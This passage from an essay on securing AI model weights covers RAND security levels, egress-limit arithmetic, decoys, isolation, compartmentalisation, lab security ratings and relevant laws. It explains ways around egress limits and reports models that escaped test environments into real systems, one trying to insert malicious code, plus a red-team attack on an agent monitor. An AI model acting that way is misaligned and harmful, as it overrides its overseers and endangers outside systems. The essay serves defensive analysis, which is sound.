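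RAND trusts individual employees and ordinary software even less above SL3. At SL4, it requires specialized hardware for every external connection to the weights and treats details of the security system as sensitive. At SL5, it requires supervision of everyone who physically enters the place where the weights are kept. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes a capable attacker will get through some of them.

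## If an attacker gets in, can the weights be kept from leaving?

Twitter's attackers could take over an account with a few clicks, but someone stealing model weights has to move a very large file, which gives the laboratory a chance to stop the theft while it is under way. Once the weights are out, the laboratory can't undo the theft the way Twitter could by returning accounts to their owners.

Twitter suffered some permanent losses too. The attackers opened the private messages of 36 accounts, and returning those accounts didn't make the messages secret again. When a thief copies weights, the laboratory loses only their secrecy. It still has its own copy and its products keep running, so it may not notice the theft.

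The damage also builds up differently than it did at Twitter, where every extra hour let the attackers hijack more accounts and even a late response limited the harm. A thief copying weights gains little until nearly the whole file has arrived, because a model with large parts missing probably won't work. A laboratory may therefore lose almost nothing if it interrupts the transfer halfway, but once the transfer finishes, it is too late to prevent the theft.

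### How an egress limit buys time

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the computing environment that holds the weights. It doesn't require anyone to recognize the thief or the file. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a 2026 page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts limits on the amount and rate of traffic with network taps, which usually read the content. A thief might hide the weights from a tap by encrypting them, but encryption wouldn't make them smaller, so the egress limit would still slow the transfer.

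A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out at 1 gigabit (one billion bits) per second would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

| Egress limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time if the thief shrinks the file to 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
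| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The limit protects the weights only if the transfer takes longer than the laboratory needs to detect and stop the theft. If the file has S bits, detection takes D seconds and the response takes R seconds, the limit must be below S ÷ (D + R) bits per second.

Twitter shut its attackers out within about 18 hours after they first discussed selling hijacked usernames. In that time, a thief could have copied the 2-terabyte file about four times at 1 gigabit per second. At 100 megabits per second, the thief would have copied about 40% of it, and at 1 megabit per second, less than half a percent.

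This comparison favors the defender too much, because Twitter's attackers revealed themselves publicly, which a thief who wanted weights would not do. The case of the contractors who took an API key from Anthropic's feedback platforms better shows how long quiet misuse can last. Their access stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web. Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of finding out, so nearly all of the delay was in detection. To protect the 2-terabyte file, a laboratory that took three weeks to notice a theft would need a transfer limit below about 9 megabits per second, whether it then stopped the theft in 90 minutes or instantly.

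### How low the limit can go

A laboratory can't set its egress limit below what it has to send its customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 terabyte. From these estimates, it concludes that an egress limit alone would delay the theft of the weights by about one day. One terabyte a day is roughly 93 megabits per second, close to the second row of the table.

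A reader of the post suggested newer figures of 1 to 10 terabytes for each data center's daily output and 1 to 10 terabytes for the weights. With those figures, a thief who could use the whole allowance would need between 2.4 hours and 10 days to copy the weights out. Both estimates are guesses from public remarks, though Anthropic did describe its weights as "multi-terabyte" in February 2026.

But a thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers. Their requests would fail for a day, and somebody would notice. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the earlier post that set out this defense, similarly argues that even if a strict limit proves impractical, having to control a large share of the outgoing traffic could be a serious obstacle. A thief could still take 1% of the traffic and probably go unnoticed for longer. But if the limit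 is 1 terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model that way would take 100 days, which gives the laboratory months to discover the theft.

Compressing the text sent to customers would allow a lower egress limit. If the text shrank to a tenth of its size, the limit could fall by the same factor, and copying out the weights would take ten days instead of one. Clusters that serve no customers can have much stricter limits. A training cluster takes in enormous amounts of data, which an egress limit doesn't restrict, but it needs to send out far less.

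### Ways around the limit

A thief can also compress the weights. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two shrinks the 2-terabyte file to 0.5 terabytes. The copy loses some precision but usually still works well, and developers often run their own models in such compact formats. At 100 megabits per second, the theft would take 11 hours instead of 44, so Twitter's 18-hour response would have come too late. A laboratory should therefore base its calculation on the smallest useful copy of the model rather than the file it stores.

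A speed limit on each connection is much weaker than it looks, because a thief can use many connections at once. At 1 megabit per second each, 50 connections could copy the full 2 terabytes in under four days, while one would take six months. The laboratory has to cap the total across all connections and every site that holds a copy. Anthropic's main models run on three other companies' clouds as well as its own service, so a thief inside several of them could take a different part of the file from each.

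A finished model's weights don't change, so a thief who loses access halfway through can return months later for the rest. Alarms should therefore measure the total data sent out over several weeks as well as the current rate.

Physical media bypass the network. A portable drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second could copy the 2-terabyte file in about 33 minutes. In their framework for research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ban external storage devices from level 3 upward. The risk comes mainly from malicious insiders and people working inside data centers. A caller in another country who has captured a login can't plug in a drive and would have to persuade an employee to do it.

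The laboratory's own transfers are harder to deal with. When it opens a new data center, it has to send the weights there, which would take six months at 1 megabit per second. It therefore needs a faster route, and an attacker will look for it. The laboratory can restrict that route to a short list of destinations. Anthropic says it uses technical controls to prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its own security perimeter. But the list of destinations keeps growing, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the company's concern that new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity.

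*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* describes a hypothetical chip whose only outgoing wire can carry at most 100 gigabytes a day. Even an attacker with complete control of the chip would need 20 days to send the 2-terabyte file. This works because the limit sits outside the machine the attacker controls, but the person who controls the wire can still change the limit.

A social engineer would target that person. A caller could tell a network engineer that customers are losing service and ask for a higher limit for one night. Changes to the limit therefore need a second person's approval as much as access to the weights does. In 2025, Anthropic described extra reviews for some changes to its security code, and by February 2026 it also had automatic tests of its network rules. For example, a test can check that two machines meant to be isolated from each other still can't exchange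 traffic. That would catch a rule that someone had quietly relaxed, unless the same person could also change the test.

### What Anthropic has reported about its limits

When Anthropic announced its egress limits in May 2025, it called them "preliminary" and presented them as more experimental than its other new controls. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed. Anthropic said that setting the limits had already helped by forcing it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

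In February 2026, the company said that the limits made large-scale copying of weights slower and easier to detect. This claim is more modest than the goal it had set in 2025. The limits were still on its list of controls in August, though they may be among those with redacted caveats.

None of these descriptions gives a rate, so nobody outside the company can compare how long a transfer would take with how long the company needs to detect a theft. The company has good reason to keep this secret, since a thief who knew the threshold could stay just below it. OpenAI has said that it limits the rate of access to its unreleased weights, which may include a cap on data leaving its network.

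### Monitoring and decoys

An egress limit without monitoring only delays the theft. Anthropic monitors for unusual bandwidth use, and its security systems can block the suspicious traffic. The company also collects security logs centrally and uses software to search them for anomalies. This technology is ordinary and available, but coverage is incomplete. Anthropic's safety roadmap sets a target of January 1, 2027 for central records of all its critical AI development, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models.

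Decoys can further shorten the time to detection by raising the alarm before the real transfer begins. A decoy could be a file that looks like a model's weights. Under a strict egress limit, a large decoy would also waste the thief's time, since copying 2 terabytes of random numbers takes as long as copying a real model of that size. Anthropic hasn't said whether its decoys include false weights. These would work only if the attacker couldn't tell which files the company's own systems use.

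### Encryption in use

Laboratories can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping the weights encrypted in memory. Only a protected part of the hardware can decrypt them, after it has proved which software it is running. An intruder who controlled the rest of the server could then copy the weights only in encrypted form. Encryption can also protect weights after they are stolen, as long as the key stays secret.

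Encryption does less against a stolen login. If an employee can read the decrypted weights, an attacker who takes over that employee's account can too. The protection is strongest when no person can obtain the key and only approved programs can use the weights.

Hardware for confidential computing exists, but that does not mean a laboratory can easily use it throughout its work. In February 2026, Anthropic was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing for all its model research and development, according to *Previous goals*, an archive of its roadmap. It did not choose the study as one of its two ambitious security projects that April. Anthropic may use the technology in parts of its systems, but it was evidently far from using it everywhere.

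### Isolated networks

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the outside world, so its egress limit is effectively zero. An attacker would need to get someone or something physically inside. But customers need answers from the model. In May 2025, Thiergart listed it as an open question whether a laboratory at SL5 could keep running models for users at all. A compromise is to allow a few narrow, closely controlled connections, but the laboratory must then limit what data they carry.

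Anthropic's view of isolated networks changed during 2026. In May it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October 19 it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was planning to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", though it gave no date. Most of the work had gone into measuring how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and it had not focused on the physical security such a network would also need. Running finished models in isolation is easier than doing all research that way, because researchers constantly bring in new code and data.

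A configuration mistake can break isolation. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models reached the internet from another company's test environment because it was misconfigured. The models then got into real computer systems without authorization. These incidents happened during security tests and did not involve the theft of weights, but a laboratory that relied on isolation would have to keep checking that its network was isolated.

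### Why research secrets are harder to contain

An egress limit does almost nothing to protect a laboratory's research methods, which are also valuable. A thousand-word explanation of a training technique takes up about 6 kilobytes. At 1 megabit per second, the limit that delays the 2-terabyte file for six months, an attacker could send out the explanation in a twentieth of a second. A training program of 50,000 lines might take only about 16 seconds.

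Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as the lack of a natural "size defense". They found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Experts at their workshop said such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Large and complicated engineering systems are harder to steal but not always what a competitor most needs.

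The researchers list 44 ways to steal such techniques. Six apply only to techniques, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Surveillance also matters more. A hidden camera might be only one step in stealing weights, but it could capture a whole technique from a whiteboard. A social engineer might not need a login, since they could call a researcher, pose as a collaborator and ask how something works.

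Since a laboratory can't slow these leaks down, the researchers rely mainly on dividing research into compartments, with stricter separation at each level:

- At level 2, teams informally share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it.
- At level 3, the laboratory defines formal compartments and monitors information moving between them.
- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments.
- At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

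Strict compartments hinder research more than an egress limit, which most researchers might rarely notice, because AI research often depends on combining ideas from different areas. Internal AI tools can also undo the separation, because a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may show a user material from a compartment they aren't allowed to see. The experts at the workshop mostly agreed on how burdensome the strictest measures would be and how much protection they would give, but not on whether the protection was worth the burden.

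A laboratory doesn't have to protect its weights and its techniques equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a laboratory aiming for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That could be a sensible use of a limited budget, since the weights' size makes them easier to defend than ideas. But the laboratory would be accepting that a capable state could probably learn how it builds its models, even without obtaining a copy of one.

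## How well protected are laboratories now, and who checks?

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the middle level of RAND's scale. Reuters could not verify the rating, according to the Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, which carries the Reuters summary. If the rating is right, the two companies can probably stop most criminals but not a capable foreign intelligence service.

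The difference between being at SL3 and just below it is larger than it sounds, because SL3 is the first level that should stop insiders. A company just below it may be well defended against outsiders but still exposed to an employee with access, or to a caller who has taken over that employee's laptop.

### The rating and Anthropic's objection

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen thinks stronger protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*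 (Mehta, 2026). These measures could slow the development of new models.

According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outsider can read that Anthropic requires a second person's approval for access to weights but can't see how often approvers refuse a request or how low the egress limit is. The missing information could raise or lower the rating, though, since RAND may not know about some of Anthropic's defenses and can't see the exceptions that Anthropic has redacted from its reports.

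Anthropic's own statements also support part of the rating. RAND's definition of SL3 covers insiders with significant access, and Anthropic says its current protections do not, so it falls short of SL3 on insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models, puts the security of frontier companies at roughly SL3.

Anthropic could answer its own objection by giving RAND access to its internal systems. On the day the Financial Times article appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have that kind of access to developers' systems so they can assess models and safety measures.

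The same day, the New York Times reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used an AI tool called Artex to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. If intelligence agencies can't reliably keep such attackers out, a laboratory that fails to do so isn't necessarily careless, but a few more years of ordinary security work probably won't be enough to protect it.

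### What Anthropic said in August

Faisal reports that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* said the company's security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough, and that Anthropic was investing heavily to improve it. According to the report, the company still treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope, along with states that can combine previously unknown software flaws into a new attack.

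Anthropic's February report had also excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. This matters because some criminal groups work for governments part of the time, and a company under attack often can't tell whom they are working for at the time.

Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect, partly because of its other safeguards. As it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation more difficult, people who want an unrestricted model have fewer ways to get one, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive. It also expects attackers to benefit from better models faster than defenders do.

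Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for external review of such statements, including how reviewers are chosen, what they can access and what their reviews should contain. thezvi points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not. Readers therefore have only Anthropic's word for how well its ten listed controls work. The company has a reason to make its security look good, so its admissions of weakness are more credible than its claims of strength.

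### What other developers publish

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations apply to models that reach certain abilities, so they don't show how secure Google's weights are today. SL2 is also lower than the level the Financial Times's sources gave for OpenAI and Anthropic.

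OpenAI publishes a list of its controls, which was compared earlier with Anthropic's. Such a list shows what kinds of protection exist, but not how well they work. Two companies could both truthfully list "multi-party approval" even if only one of them refuses suspicious requests.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information. This is close to what Anthropic claims for ASL-3, but xAI gave much less detail to support it. Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The second condition would allow Meta to skip a protection because it cost too much.

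Even a perfect description of a laboratory's own defenses would not fully show how well its weights are protected, because most laboratories run their models in other companies' data centers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the weights are at most as secure as those data centers.

### Getting into the company without reaching the weights

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The trade publication eSecurity Planet reported both companies' accounts:

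| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Salary records and internal messages | A limited set of systems, including some customers' contact and account details |
| What they did not reach | | Model weights, source code and customers' conversations |
| Whether the test was proper | It followed the standards of security research | It broke the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program, and Cathedral overstated the risk |

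A bug bounty program pays outsiders who find security flaws, provided they follow the company's rules about what they may attack and when they must stop. The two accounts of the intrusion itself are compatible. Salary records are sensitive, but having them does not necessarily help someone get the weights.

The case shows that an attacker can enter an AI company without reaching its weights, which is the result Anthropic's separation of its networks should produce. It is weaker evidence that the separation would stop a determined attacker. Cathedral's agents had less than a day, while a spy with the same access would stay longer, and no published account indicates that the agents tried to reach the weights and failed.

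The information the agents found would also help a social engineer. Salary records could show which employees are senior and which are poorly paid, and internal messages could show who works with whom, how colleagues talk to each other and what a normal request looks like. Twitter's attackers similarly used their first stolen login to learn whom to call next.

OpenAI had a comparable intrusion in 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its AI technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the weights may have been safer than the research ideas. OpenAI's executives told staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion, and of any risk to the weights or research,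 only when the New York Times reported it more than a year later.

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026).

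Hacktron and Cathedral both had few people and capable AI models. RAND's levels rank attackers partly by how many people they have, but one skilled person can now do more of the work that used to require a team. An unchanged defense that met SL2 or SL3 in 2024 may therefore no longer meet that level today.

### What became of New York's proposal

After investigating Twitter, the New York State Department of Financial Services argued that large social media companies had become too important to be left to oversee their own security. It proposed supervising them the way the United States supervises its biggest financial firms. A council would designate certain platforms as systemically important, and a dedicated regulator would supervise them. The regulator would also run stress tests, like those that check whether a bank could survive a severe recession, to see how well the platforms would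 withstand threats such as hacking and election interference.

Congress did not create such a regulator. The closest equivalent is in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the risks they pose to society and to pay for an independent audit. The European Commission has also run stress tests with platforms before elections. But these rules mostly concern illegal content, disinformation and service design, rather than whether a caller could trick a support worker into giving up a login.

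New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is an unexpected successor to the proposal. It sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers of frontier AI models. The same department investigated Twitter and reconstructed, call by call, how the company lost control of its most sensitive tools.

### Legal duties to protect weights

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

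Under that chapter, each company must name the attackers its security should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state and insiders. The chapter lists protections, such as multi-factor authentication, filters for phishing emails, a register of every copy of the weights, and limits on how many people have direct access. A company may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same aim.

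METR (2025), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has written a sample safety framework based mainly on this chapter. It combines ready-made wording with blank sections for each developer to fill in. The code leaves much to the company, so two developers could fill in the blanks quite differently.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely more on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

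| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | AI Act duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Main duty | Name the attackers to be stopped and adopt suitable protections | Publish protections for unreleased weights and follow them | Much the same as in California |
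| First report of stolen weights | Within five days of learning of a serious breach | Within 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury | Within 72 hours, under a similar definition |
| Outside security tests | Among the listed protections | Not required | Not required, but the state office will assess developers |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

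None of the three sets a minimum security level on RAND's scale. A developer in California could publish a framework that aims to stop only amateurs, and comply with the law by following it. But the law forbids materially false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so a developer that announced two-party authorization and let half its staff bypass it would be taking a legal risk as well as a security risk.

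The code's requirement that companies consider threats from insiders is potentially stricter. Anthropic signed the code, but its ASL-3 protections don't cover threats from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could argue that they cover threats from all its other employees and that the code doesn't require protection against every insider. Only the Commission and the courts can decide whether that satisfies the code.

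The reporting rules have a larger gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and quietly used them for espionage, the California law might not require the developer to report it, because the theft may never lead to a traceable death or injury. Yet this would be one of the most serious thefts possible. The EU code is better here because it counts the removal of weights as a serious breach in itself.

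None of these provisions would necessarily stop a repeat of the Twitter attack. Twitter had multi-factor authentication in July 2020, and a general duty to use it does not ensure that a company chooses security keys. The laws could still help indirectly, because a company that must describe its protections publicly may not want to admit that it relies on codes sent by text message.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes going somewhat further on disclosure. It would have developers publish a safety framework, test results and a risk report at least every six months. The company concedes that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI, and says that complying with a federal law should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law.

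### The case for independent testing

Outsiders who read a company's disclosures learn what it believes about its security, and the company may be wrong. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological requests were off for all traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback on its models, about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught, so there was little evidence of the gap. These filters don't protect weights, but an approval rule or an egress limit could fail in the same way, and a company that has announced a control is likely to assume that it is on.

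Competition is another reason not to leave security to the companies. RAND studied how to govern the security of frontier AI, using case studies of other industries, interviews and published research, and reported that competitive pressure and inconsistent practices raise doubts about self-regulation. A laboratory that pauses research to strengthen its defenses bears the whole burden of doing so, but a theft would harm many people outside it.

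Since January 2025, the EU has required its most important banks and other financial firms to undergo the kind of test that New York's regulator had in mind. Testers imitate real attackers against a firm's live systems, usually every three years. A similar test of an AI laboratory could include phone calls to its staff.

Such calls can easily prove that a company is weak, but they can hardly prove that it is strong. Suppose testers call n employees and fool none of them. If each employee has a probability p of being fooled, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

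| Employees called, none fooled | Failure rate that could still be true |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,170 | 0.26% |

The last row is for a failure rate of one in 390, which would keep an attacker's chance of fooling at least one of 20 people below 5%. To demonstrate that rate, testers would have to call about 1,170 people without fooling anyone, and probably far fewer people than that can reach the weights at any laboratory.

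A laboratory would learn more by assuming that a call will succeed. It would give testers an ordinary employee's login and laptop, then see whether they could reach the weights, get a false request approved or send a large decoy file out of the network before anyone noticed. This would test the controls that have to work after an employee has been fooled, and the laboratory would not have to keep deceiving its own staff.

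Anthropic has allowed something similar for a different control, the system that monitors its AI agents. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking that system in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, according to thezvi. The test found problems the company had missed, but three weeks were apparently not enough to find the worst ones, so a clean result from a short test would be weak evidence that the system is secure.

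### The case for secrecy and caution

A published description of a laboratory's defenses would help attackers. A caller could use the names of approvers, the exceptions to a rule or the flaws found in a test to invent a believable story.

Outside evaluators who test new models are a risk too. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes research by Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert for RUSI, a British defense and security think tank. They warn that giving evaluators access to new models could lead to leaks of intellectual property, compromised models and exploitation by state-backed hackers. Hurel says these risks remain poorly mapped and that the precautions are not standardized. An evaluator with a small staff and access to several laboratories would be an attractive target for the kind of phone calls that deceived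 Twitter employees.

Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with safeguards removed and internet access enabled. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on the internet. One model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. The institute was testing what the models could do. A test of weight security wouldn't need to give a model such freedom, but the episode shows that even a capable government body can lose control of an evaluation.

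RAND's study adds that overly strict security requirements could hold back innovation, keep small firms out of the market and weaken the United States against its competitors. The concern about small firms is the easiest to address, because a rule could apply only to developers whose models are valuable enough for a state to try to steal.

Outside review can also turn into a formality. When the attackers called in 2020, Twitter was already under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission, which had acted after hackers gained administrative control of Twitter in 2009. The settlement, completed in 2011, required an independent assessment of the company's security every two years. Zatko later alleged that Twitter had never complied with the order. Whether or not that is true, nine years of required assessments did not stop the attackers from getting in by phone. An assessor who reads policies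 and interviews managers may never find out how a support worker responds to a caller who claims to be from the help desk.

The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold details from the public, but not from everyone. Under the EU code, the Commission's AI Office receives the full safety framework, while the public may get only a summary. California lets developers make redactions for security reasons in what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the original for five years.

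Independent testers could work the same way. They could give the full findings to the company and a regulator, and publish only who ran the test, when, what kind of attacker they imitated and whether they reached the weights. The company could have a few months to fix any flaws before publication. Customers and governments would learn much more from the published summary than they can from a list of controls, and it would be of little use to a thief.

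It is harder to settle who should do the testing. Rosen wants the US government more involved, because it has classified knowledge of how foreign services attack and specialists whom the companies can't easily hire. But a government that tests a laboratory's defenses also learns how to get past them, and a laboratory has little protection against its own government. Private testers don't have a state's powers, but they usually depend on the companies for access, and often for payment. A regulator could reduce that dependence by choosing the testers and charging the laboratory for their work.
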